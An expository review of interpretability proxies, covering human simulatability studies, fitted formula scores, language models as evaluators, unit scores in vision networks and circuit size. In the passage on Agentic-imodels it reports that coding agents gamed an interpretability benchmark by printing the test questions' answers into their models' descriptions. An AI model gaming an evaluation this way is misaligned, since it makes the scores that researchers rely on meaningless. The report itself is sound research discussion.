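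The datasets were artificial, with two to five unnamed features, so nobody could answer from knowledge of the subject. Every model was 100% accurate on its test data, so differences in accuracy can't explain the results. The correct answer was yes half the time, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time on each task and about 25% of the time on both.

| Model | Ran the model correctly | Predicted the effect of the change | Did both correctly |
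|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did significantly better with trees than with the other two models on both tasks. This fits the medical students' ratings better than it fits the order in the earlier literature, which puts linear models first. People were significantly better at predicting the effect of a change with logistic regression than with the network, but not at running the model, perhaps because the worksheets for those two models were so similar.

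The percentages overstate how many people could run each of the three models, because some people guessed correctly. If everyone who couldn't run a model guessed, only about 54% of people could run the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. These are rough estimates, since people who understand a model also make mistakes. Still, they are low for models with at most five features.

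For the network, the 54% on the second task is not significantly better than guessing, although 60% of people had just run the same network correctly. Following a worksheet evidently doesn't teach people much about how a model behaves. Simulatability may be a rather weak test of understanding when the instructions are good enough.

### What the operation count explains

Slack and colleagues tested the runtime operation count as a proxy. In a decision tree, each question takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the current node is a leaf, and comparing the value with the threshold. The leaf takes two more, so an input that goes through five questions needs 17 operations, and one that goes through ten needs 32. For logistic regression and neural networks, the count is the same for every input.

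Slack and colleagues preregistered the predictions that people would take longer and be less accurate when a model required more operations. Time did rise with the number of operations, and simulating a network sometimes took more than 30 minutes. But accuracy clearly fell only for trees. Logistic regression and networks showed no clear trend, possibly because their operation counts covered a narrower range or because some people never understood the task.

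Comparing the families does not help much either, because the ranges of operation counts for logistic regressions and networks did not overlap. Suppose the logistic regressions take 20 to 40 operations and the networks take 60 to 120. If people do worse with the networks, the extra operations could be the reason. But networks might also be harder for another reason, such as having intermediate totals that don't correspond to anything people have a name for. Separating these explanations requires a logistic regression and a network with similar counts, which the study did not have.

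This matters most for the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations and which people consistently failed to interpret. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that these failures could be due to either the number of operations or the type of model. Testing a logistic regression with many more features could have distinguished the two causes, but its worksheet would have been very long. They had already dropped a ten-feature dataset because the pilot studies took too much time.

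The evidence for the operation count is therefore best within trees. But in a tree, the count for one prediction is three times the number of questions plus two, so it ranks inputs in the same order as path length. The study supports path length as a proxy for trees, but it doesn't show that operation counts can put different model families on one scale, which was their purpose.

### Larger rule sets take longer to use

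Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied model size directly by writing sets of if-then rules by hand, instead of comparing models produced by a training program. The rules recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants worked out a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would change the result of that check.

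Six experiments, three with meals and three with medicines, recruited 150 people each. Only 367 of the 900 remained in the analysis; the others were excluded mostly because they failed the practice questions. The experiments varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts, and how often the same condition appeared.

| Change to the rules | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, meals |
|---|---|---|
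| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 seconds (not significant) | 0.9 seconds (not significant) |

A new concept slowed people down about as much as five or six extra lines, so a proxy that only counts lines would miss much of what slows people down. Naming the concept and defining it on a separate line slowed them by a further 8 seconds for meals and 13 for medicines, compared with writing it out wherever it applied. The researchers had expected the opposite. This raises a doubt about Islam and colleagues' score, which improved when they combined features into concepts, although lenders already knew those concepts and the ones in the alien tasks were new to everyone.

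None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules took longer instead of producing more mistakes. Removing everyone who failed the practice questions probably also helped hide any effect. People under time pressure might well make more errors with longer rules, but these experiments don't show it.

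Whether the extra seconds matter depends on how the rules are used. A bank might accept a rule set that takes ten seconds longer to apply if it is more accurate, but not one that loan officers apply wrongly. The type of question made a bigger difference than most changes to the rules. Deciding whether a change would alter the recommendation took people roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than working out the recommendation itself, and they got it wrong significantly more often in most of the experiments.

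### The best proxy depends on the data

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) searched for the decision tree that people could use fastest, without relying on the trees' scores on any proxy. They trained 500 trees for each dataset and kept those above an accuracy threshold. Machine-learning researchers then predicted a tree's output for several inputs while a program timed them. The program used the times to choose which tree to test next, and repeated this for ten rounds.

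The search ended with the tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths on a dataset about poisonous mushrooms, but with the tree that used the fewest features on census data about income. A bank that had validated node count on one dataset could therefore pick the wrong tree on another, even with the same kind of model and the same task. In the researchers' simulations, the best tree by one proxy could also rank far down the list by another.

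This is suggestive, not conclusive, because the published results with people cover only one search per dataset and a small, unusual group of participants. In an earlier pilot with crowd workers, times varied too much between people to be useful, so Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model.

### Metrics for explanations

Some researchers have used explanations of a single model to compare metrics with people's performance. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) studied three methods that score each pixel of an image by its importance to a neural network's prediction. The network classified faces as angry or happy. Sixty-two people did the same task while seeing only the pixels that a method ranked highest, from 5% of the image up to 60%. A better explanation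 should let people recognise the emotion from fewer pixels.

People clearly did best with guided backpropagation, then with layerwise relevance propagation, and worst with the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. Biessmann and Refiano also tested a metric that needs no people, giving the same partly hidden images to the network and measuring its accuracy. This metric did not rank the methods consistently, and the plain gradient sometimes came first.

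However, the network was very poor. It classified 59% of 114 faces correctly, while always answering "happy" would have got 61%, since 69 of them were happy. Its predictions unsurprisingly failed to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, and the same metric might do better with a more accurate network. The people were also judging the face rather than predicting the network's answer, so a method could have done well just by producing a clearer face.

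Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided the second problem. Their 1,150 participants studied images and a network's predictions, and some also saw one of six kinds of explanation. They then predicted the network's answers on new images without any explanation. The usefulness of an explanation was the accuracy of participants who had seen it divided by the accuracy of those who had seen none, so a score above 1 meant that the explanation had helped.

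The results varied widely between tasks. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights important regions, scored 1.34 on a network that used the background to tell huskies from wolves. The best methods scored 1.13 on pictures of leaves from two plant families. No method helped significantly on two similar species of fox, where the network had misclassified half the examples.

Colin and colleagues compared these scores with a popular measure of faithfulness, calculated by removing the pixels marked as important in an explanation and recording how far the network's confidence falls. Faithfulness was a poor predictor of usefulness, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. Simpler explanations were more useful in the husky task, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. With only six methods per task, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, the results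 do not support choosing explanations by faithfulness alone.

Both studies rank explanations rather than models. They kept the network the same within each task and changed only the explanation, so they can't show whether a tree is easier to understand than a forest. They are still relevant to proxies that score a model by how well a simple explanation fits it, such as the error of LIME's linear approximations. A faithful explanation may be useless to people, in which case a good fit would be little evidence of the model's interpretability.

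### Fitting a proxy to people's answers

Researchers can collect people's answers first and fit a proxy to them, instead of guessing which properties matter and testing them afterwards. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* did this for mathematical formulas. Each of its 334 survey participants answered eight questions, typically four about a formula's outputs and four about how it behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it ever becomes negative. Participants also stated how confident they were.

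The researchers grouped formulas with similar structure, which left 73 groups with at least ten answers each. They multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, and fitted this equation to the results, as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5n − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here s is the total number of variables, constants and operations, and n is the number of operations. f is the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and c is the number of times one of these acts directly on the result of another, as in the sine of a square root. A higher score means a more interpretable formula.

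Each extra feature in a linear model adds a weight, a variable, a multiplication and an addition, which lowers the score by 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.8 points. Taking the square root of a variable lowers the score by 4.1 points. Putting that square root inside a sine lowers it by another 8.6, about as much as five extra features. Unlike the fitted equation, a plain count of components would treat the sine as just one more item.

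The equation explains roughly half of the variation in the scores of groups left out of the fitting, which is respectable for four simple counts. It shouldn't be trusted far beyond the survey's formulas, which had at most four variables. It gives a credit model with six weights and a constant a score of 68, but it gives one with 44 weights a score slightly below zero, which is impossible for a share of correct answers multiplied by confidence. Including confidence in the score is also debatable, since people can be confident about explanations they have misread.

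The researchers then used the equation to guide a search for accurate, interpretable formulas. This search tended to find more accurate formulas than one that minimised size, and the formulas were often longer but had fewer sines and similar operations. The researchers describe these formulas as arguably more interpretable, but they did not test them on a new group of people. That would be the natural way to check any fitted proxy, because a search can find formulas that score well on the proxy but are hard to interpret for reasons it doesn't measure.

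### Learning one person's preferences

A single equation for everyone doesn't account for differences between users. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) introduced ML-PIE, a system that learns what one person finds interpretable. While it searches for formulas, it shows the user two at a time, and the user picks the more interpretable one. A small neural network trained on these choices scores new formulas, and the system shows the user those whose scores are most uncertain. A session takes about ten minutes.

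Sixty-one engineering students used it on data about house prices, credit risk or both. Afterwards they compared formulas from their own session with equally accurate ones from searches that minimised size, without knowing which was which. The students had little preference between simple formulas. Among more complex ones, they preferred their personalised formulas by a margin of about 20% on the housing data, but the ones chosen by size by about 7% on the credit data. The credit formulas were mostly sums and differences, so size may already have captured most of what made them hard to read.

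The system also produced a ranking of about 9,000 formulas for each student. Virgolin and colleagues compared the rankings on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the average for random orders. On average, students' rankings differed by 0.13 from each other and by 0.25 from a ranking by size. Most students therefore seemed to share a view of interpretability that size captured only partly, although a few disagreed strongly. Some of the agreement may come from the method, because every student's network was first trained on the earlier fitted equation.

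The students chose between formulas with unnamed variables, and nobody checked whether they could use the ones they preferred. Personalised proxies therefore have the same weakness as ratings.

### Language models as stand-in users

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers have started to give the tests to language models instead. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to score whole fitted models from any family. They fit a model to artificial data and print it as text, such as an equation or a tree. The language model, usually GPT-4o, reads only this text and answers questions about the fitted model. It might have to predict an output, name the most important feature or find an input that would produce a given output. The score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

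On 157 questions, ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 and a small tree with eight leaves scored 0.66. An explainable boosting machine scored 0.49, and TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, scored 0.17. This broadly matches the usual order of model families. Linear regression scored slightly higher than the tree, whereas Slack and colleagues found the reverse with people, although the tasks were different. Long sums are tedious and error-prone for people but may be fairly easy for a language model, so their scores could well differ on large linear models.

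Replacing GPT-4o with two other language models gave similar results, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 between their scores. This shows that the score is reasonably stable, but not that it matches people's understanding. Singh and colleagues say its link to human interpretability is unclear. They built the score mainly to help AI agents analyse data, and it may not need to match people's understanding for that purpose.

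The score can also be manipulated. When Singh and colleagues had coding agents invent new models to score highly, some of the agents printed the answers to the test questions in their models' descriptions. These models did much worse on questions the agents had not seen. Other models legitimately scored well by printing a simplified equation while using a more precise one to make predictions. In those cases the language model is partly rating an explanation that may leave out some of what the model does.

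A stand-in user can also answer correctly without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers, such as one that guesses people's professions from their biographies. The classifier had got half of the test examples wrong, so a language model that always gave the true answer would have matched it only 50% of the time. On several datasets, language models matched the classifier more than 70% of the time without seeing any explanations or examples of its behaviour. They apparently solved the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

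Adding explanations changed little. For a set of three medical professions, one method described the dentist class with words about dentistry and teeth and another with words about scholarship and professors, yet both led to the same average score. Hiding the class names stopped the language models from answering directly. But an explanation that only revealed which hidden label meant "surgeon" then beat every real method, even though it did not describe how the classifier worked.

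A ranking of models would face the same difficulty. If a language model can already predict which borrowers tend to default, any accurate credit model will look easy to simulate, however complicated it is. Singh and colleagues largely avoid this by testing on artificial data. Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the classifier's errors, adding a baseline that leaks the labels, and using several language models. The last step is of limited help, because three of the four language models they tested agreed on about 85% of their predictions and showed the same small benefit from explanations.

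Proxies can correlate highly with people's results on narrow tasks with right answers, such as spotting the odd example out for a feature inside a neural network. Agreement looks weaker for opinions about explanations. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) had people and language models rate explanations of recommendations, and the two groups agreed on the rank of only the baseline explanation. Larger language models matched people more closely. Both groups tended to rate longer explanations higher, with rank correlations of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for language models, whereas most measures of size count smaller as better.

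None of this shows that a language model can reliably judge how interpretable a whole model is. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which uses language models to judge how comprehensible decision trees are, calls the gap between their evaluations and human perception an open question. A sensible first step would be to give people and language models the same questions about the same trees, linear models and networks.

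Until someone does that, a small study with people is probably more useful than a large one with language models. In their 2018 simulations, Lage and colleagues treated one proxy as the truth and looked for the best model by measuring that proxy on only a few inputs. This often worked better than measuring a different proxy precisely on many inputs, although neural networks needed a larger sample than trees.

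## Ranking neural networks by automated scores

A panel's single rating of 4 out of 5 for neural networks as a class can't help anyone choose between two of them. Measures of size aren't much better, because an image classifier with 7 million parameters and one with 89 million are both far too large to read. Having people run such models by hand wouldn't work either, since participants in Slack and colleagues' study consistently failed with networks that took more than about 100 operations.

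Researchers score a network's internal parts for interpretability and average the results. They usually score units. A unit can be a single neuron or, in an image network, a channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image). A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. To find what a unit responds to, researchers run many images through the network and collect those that produce the highest activations. If these all show striped animals, the unit probably detects stripes.

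### Testing people on single units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, turned this idea into a test with right answers. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The participant then picks which of two new images activates the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine networks.

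The networks all scored around 80% when the examples were real photographs. They ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images, but neither network size nor training set size made a practical difference. GoogLeNet, the smallest network and almost a decade old, scored higher than some of the newest ones, though most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

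If people guess whenever they don't understand a unit, a score of 80% means they understood only about 60% of the units. The researchers had also made the test as easy as possible by taking the new images from the extreme ends of a large collection. When they retested two networks with slightly less extreme images, around the 99th percentile of activation, scores dropped sharply. Participants could recognise a unit's strongest examples but had a limited grasp of how it behaves otherwise.

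The test is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running it on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### Replacing the participants

A program can take the same test if it can judge which images look alike. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had a program pick whichever new image was most similar to any of the nine strong examples, then compared its choices with people's. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers of one network and was weaker in later layers. This could be because later layers tend to respond to whole objects, and two pictures of dogs may have little colour or texture in common.

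Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, got much closer to people's results with their Machine Interpretability Score. They used a newer similarity measure, which its developers had adjusted to match human judgements, and compared each new image with the weak examples as well as the strong ones. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

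probability = σ(α × (Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Δ₊ is the average similarity of the correct image to the strong examples minus its average similarity to the weak ones. Δ₋ is the same difference for the wrong image. σ is the S-shaped curve from logistic regression, and α sets how quickly confidence grows with the difference in similarity. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 pairs of new images.

Suppose the correct image has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the wrong image has 0.35 and 0.40. Then Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 0.30 − (−0.05), or 0.35. The paper gives α as 0.16. Dividing by α makes more sense than multiplying, and gives a probability of 0.90. Multiplying can't be right because similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the probability could never exceed about 0.65, yet some published scores average 0.99.

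Across individual units, the score's correlation with people's results was 0.80. This is close to the maximum, because Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that the noise from having only about 30 participants per unit would limit even a perfect score to 0.82. Across networks, the rank correlation was 0.94, but this covers 14 conditions rather than nine networks, since two networks appear in several settings. If those settings include the harder versions of the test, some of the agreement comes from differences in test difficulty rather than differences between networks.

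The best evidence comes from predictions that the researchers made before collecting any answers. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks, then recruited 236 people. The program's scores averaged 0.99 for the high-scoring units and about 0.6 for the low-scoring ones. People's results were close to these values, and their results for randomly chosen units fell in between. Few proxies for whole models have passed a test like this.

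### Scoring 835 networks

Because automated scoring required no paid participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. Much of the difference between networks came from their lowest-scoring units, and some networks had a distinct group of units that scored barely above chance.

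More accurate networks tended to score lower. The paper reports a rank correlation between accuracy and score of −0.55 in its text and −0.59 in its chart. This supports DARPA's falling curve considerably more strongly than the studies of tabular data do, although it concerns only networks and only their units.

The score's behaviour during training makes the result harder to interpret. When the researchers trained a network for 100 passes through the data, its score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as accuracy improved. A network that had barely started to learn scored higher than any of the 835 finished ones. The researchers suggest that early in training, units detect simple things such as colours, and more complex detectors later replace them. Colour detectors are easy for people to recognise, but knowing that a network contains many of them may not help much to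 explain why it called a particular photograph a fish.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

A unit can be hard to understand because its theme is vague or because it has two clear but unrelated themes. Researchers call the latter kind of unit polysemantic. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measure the two problems separately. Their program, SemanticLens, collects a unit's strongest examples and uses another network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar meanings get similar lists. It then computes

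clarity = average similarity over all pairs of examples

polysemanticity = 1 − similarity between the totals of two clusters of examples

Suppose a unit's 30 strongest examples are 15 cats and 15 cars, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.2 between them. Its clarity is 0.54 and its polysemanticity is 0.78. Suppose another unit's 30 examples share a loose theme, such as "outdoors", and every pair has a similarity of 0.54. Its clarity is also 0.54, but splitting its examples into two equal clusters gives a polysemanticity of only 0.05. The first unit may be easier to understand despite the identical clarity, because someone could describe it fairly well as "cats or cars".

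More than 218 crowd workers took part in studies of these measures, and the correlations with their judgements were above 0.74. In a task where people had to spot the odd concept out of three, the measures often did better than the participants. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a computed measure may be more reliable than people, though they note that crowd workers tend to hurry. But a measure meant to estimate what people understand should also fail where they fail, so outperforming them isn't an advantage.

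Results from SemanticLens and the Machine Interpretability Score seem to conflict on how training affects interpretability. Dreyer and colleagues found that a more extensively trained version of one network had clearer units than the original, whereas more accurate networks tended to be less interpretable across the 835 networks. The pair that Dreyer and colleagues compared could easily be an exception to this trend. They also scored only the layer just before the output, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over nearly all layers, and training may affect that layer differently from the others. Researchers who rank networks should therefore state which layers they scored.

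### Descriptions of units in language models

In a language model, a unit's strongest examples are pieces of text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual way of scoring units. One language model reads the examples and writes a description, such as "legal terms in contracts". A language model then uses the description to predict when the unit will be active, and the unit's score is the accuracy of those predictions. Averaging the unit scores gives a score for the whole set. In OpenAI's 2023 version, GPT-4 simulated the unit's activations. A 2024 system from EleutherAI, a research group, instead has the model predict which passages activate the unit, and costs about 150 times less.

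The score depends on both the unit and its description, so a low score could mean that the unit is confusing or that the description is poor. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that structural shortcuts in the test data can also inflate scores. For example, if the passages that activate a unit happen to be longer than the others, a language model could pick them out by length without using the description.

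Subtracting a baseline would remove much of this problem. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy at predicting a model's behaviour with the explanation, minus their accuracy without it. The same subtraction would work when a language model scores descriptions. If the language model finds the right passages 80% of the time with a description and 75% without it, the description has added only 5 percentage points.

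### Are neurons the right units?

Low scores might mean researchers are scoring the wrong parts of the network. Many interpretability researchers think networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this by rewriting the neurons' activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If features are much easier to understand than neurons, scoring them instead could raise a network's average a lot without changing the network.

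Evidence is mixed on whether combinations of neurons score as more interpretable than single neurons. In one image network, Klindt and colleagues found that combinations scored higher on a measure of how similar the images that most strongly activated them were. In an exploratory 2024 comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between an image network's own units and the features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

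Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Roughly, this means that explaining a behaviour takes no more neurons than features. The finding weakens one of the main reasons for replacing neurons with features, although a short list of neurons is only helpful if people can tell what each one does.

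Changing how a network works can also make its parts easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined language models trained to have mostly zero weights. A substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

### The size of a circuit

Scores for individual units leave out the connections between them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) measures circuits, which include these connections. A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Its nodes are neurons and similar small components, and its edges are the nonzero weights that connect them.

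Researchers at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes, called a circuit, that still performed well enough when every other node was held at its average activation. A model's score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in its circuits across the tasks, and lower is better. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At any given level of task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

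One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. Later in the network, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching mark.

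This example is easy to follow, but it is among the simplest. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability" and did not test whether other people understand smaller circuits better.

The geometric mean can also hide a circuit too large for anyone to follow. If 19 tasks have circuits with 10 edges each and one has a circuit with 10,000, the geometric mean is about 14 and the ordinary mean is about 510. The geometric mean better describes a typical task, but an auditor might care most about the 10,000-edge circuit.

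Circuit size and parameter count can rank models differently. Making the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved their predictions and shrank their circuits. A count of all parameters, including zeros, would rank the wider models as less interpretable. At a fixed total size, however, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions.

Interpretable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and are unsure whether complex behaviour has any simple description.

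### Scoring an explanation by its length

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a more general measure based on compression. Imagine sending someone a description of what a network does, using as few bits as possible. One way is to send an explanation and then the corrections needed to recover the network's actual behaviour:

total length = length of explanation + length of corrections

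The first part measures complexity and the second measures how unfaithful the explanation is. Suppose explanation A takes 200 bits and needs 900 bits of corrections, while B takes 500 and needs 100. B has the shorter total, 600 bits against 1,100. But Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a limit on unfaithfulness and choose the shortest explanation within it. If the limit is 1,000 bits of corrections, both qualify and A is chosen because it is shorter. If the limit is 500, only B qualifies. The user has to set the limit, much as the decision maker does in Gauriat and colleagues' method for rules.

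Applied to whole networks, this method would rank one network above another if its explanation were shorter and equally faithful. Its advantage is that it counts both the parts and the wiring between them. Splitting a network into thousands of trivial parts would make each part easy to describe but make the description of the wiring very long. The method also requires each description to be detailed enough to reconstruct the part it describes, which rules out calling every unit "a mathematical function".

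The weak point is the code that determines how many bits each idea takes. Gauderis and colleagues accept that this depends on the reader, as the size of a cognitive chunk does, and suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures that researchers expect people to find easier. Their guarantee that compression improves explanations holds if the code orders structures by how difficult people find them. But anyone proposing a proxy has to show that its scores match that order, so the guarantee assumes the hardest part. The paper is theoretical and does not score any networks.

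### From units to the whole network

An average over units is probably a poor measure of how well people can understand a whole network, partly because it ignores the number of units. Reading descriptions of GoogLeNet's 7,000 units, at one minute each, would take about 117 hours. A network with 70,000 equally clear units would take ten times as long but get the same score.

People may also understand most of the units and still be unable to follow a prediction. Suppose they understand 60% of units, as the 2023 test suggests, and a prediction depends on ten of them. If their chance of understanding each unit is independent of the others, they would understand all ten less than 1% of the time. Understanding only the most important units might be enough, but a plain average doesn't show whether people understand those, because it gives every unit equal weight.

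Raising a network's average interpretability can make other parts of it less clear. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, using a different mathematical function inside the neurons of Anthropic's language models raised the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%, but it may have made some of the remaining features harder to find. A score based on that share would improve either way.

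Dreyer and colleagues' work on skin cancer shows how understanding individual units can fall short of understanding the whole network. They used SemanticLens to find units in a diagnostic network that responded to plasters, rulers and red skin, none of which should affect a diagnosis. Scoring and labelling the units succeeded in showing the researchers what was wrong. But after they removed 40 such units from a layer of 512, the network remained highly sensitive to these features, and adding a red tint still cut its accuracy on harmless cases by more than 20%. Retraining on altered images worked much better. The labels may all have been right, but they didn't account for everything the network did with red skin.

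Gauderis and colleagues give a general reason for this. If researchers divide a network into the wrong parts, even perfect descriptions of those parts won't explain its behaviour.

Circuits come closer to explaining behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models tracked how deeply a Python list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new mistake is much better evidence of understanding than recognising a unit's strongest examples, though this test covers only one behaviour.

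Researchers could check the averages with a similar test. They could take several networks with different average unit scores, show people the units involved in some predictions, and ask them to predict each network's answers on new images. Neither Zimmermann and colleagues nor Dreyer and colleagues did this. The study would also need a comparison group that wasn't shown the units, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment.
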